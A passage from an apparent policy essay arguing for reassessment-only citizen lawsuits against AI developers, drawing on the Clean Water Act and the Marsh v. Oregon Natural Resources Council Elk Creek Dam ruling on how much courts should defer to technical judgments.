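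### Lawsuits that ask only for a reassessment

Private lawsuits would do the most to establish publicly what "material" means, as they did in securities law. They would also let someone act when a regulator is short of staff or unwilling to offend a powerful company.

Copying securities class actions would be a mistake, however. Without a share price there is no simple way to calculate damages, and an increased risk of catastrophe that everyone shares may not count as the concrete injury that federal courts require. Exchanging evidence could expose a working way to bypass safeguards or a way to steal a model. Fear of large awards could also lead developers to keep fewer of the written records that a later reviewer most needs.

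Environmental law offers a more limited kind of suit. Under the Clean Water Act, citizens can sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, which allows the government or the company to act first. An AI law could adopt a shorter notice period and let plaintiffs ask only for a reassessment. A developer that lost would only have to do the reassessment, so lawyers hoping for a large settlement would have little reason to sue. Plaintiffs would still have trouble learning what the developer knew, so judges would need to examine sensitive evidence in private.

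### The Elk Creek Dam

A judge in such a suit would still have to decide whether a technical finding was important. The US Supreme Court considered how judges should do this in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), probably the closest American precedent for a reassessment trigger. Federal agencies had to study the environmental effects of major projects, and to supplement the study if "significant" new information emerged. While the Army Corps of Engineers was building a dam at Elk Creek in Oregon, environmental groups demanded a new supplement, citing a memorandum by state biologists suggesting greater harm to fish and a soil survey suggesting muddier water downstream.

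The justices unanimously sided with the Corps. Justice Stevens wrote that an agency need not start again whenever new information appears, because it would then always be waiting for an update. It must start again if major action remains to be taken and the information shows a significant effect that the agency has not considered. Like the adapted test, this standard depends on what the agency already knew and what the new information means for a decision that is still open.

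Stevens also held that judges should overturn the agency's answer only if it is "arbitrary or capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important factor or made a clear error of judgment. The significance of the two documents was a technical question, and when specialists disagree on such a question, an agency may rely on its own qualified experts, even if a judge finds the opposing experts more persuasive. But judges must still study the record and make sure that the agency's decision was reasoned. The Corps had analysed the new claims and explained in writing why it thought them less important than the groups did.

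This kind of review means judges don't need expertise in biology or AI. But it also lets some wrong decisions stand, because a critic with the better argument still loses if the agency's reasons were respectable.

Judges would do much more harm by giving developers the same deference. The Corps had its own interest in finishing the dam, but it was a public agency without shareholders, and the law had given it the decision. A developer can nearly always find one qualified employee who thinks a finding is unimportant, so it would almost never lose under the same standard. Canada's Supreme Court refused to defer to managers' business judgment in the Lundin case, and courts should likewise refuse to defer to developers.

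Courts could more safely defer to a regulator or panel that had seen the evidence and answered the developer's critics. Suppose the AI Office had read METR's study, heard Anthropic's response and explained in writing whether the earlier justification still held. A court could then check whether the Office had considered the right evidence and given sensible reasons, without deciding itself how fast AI research was moving.
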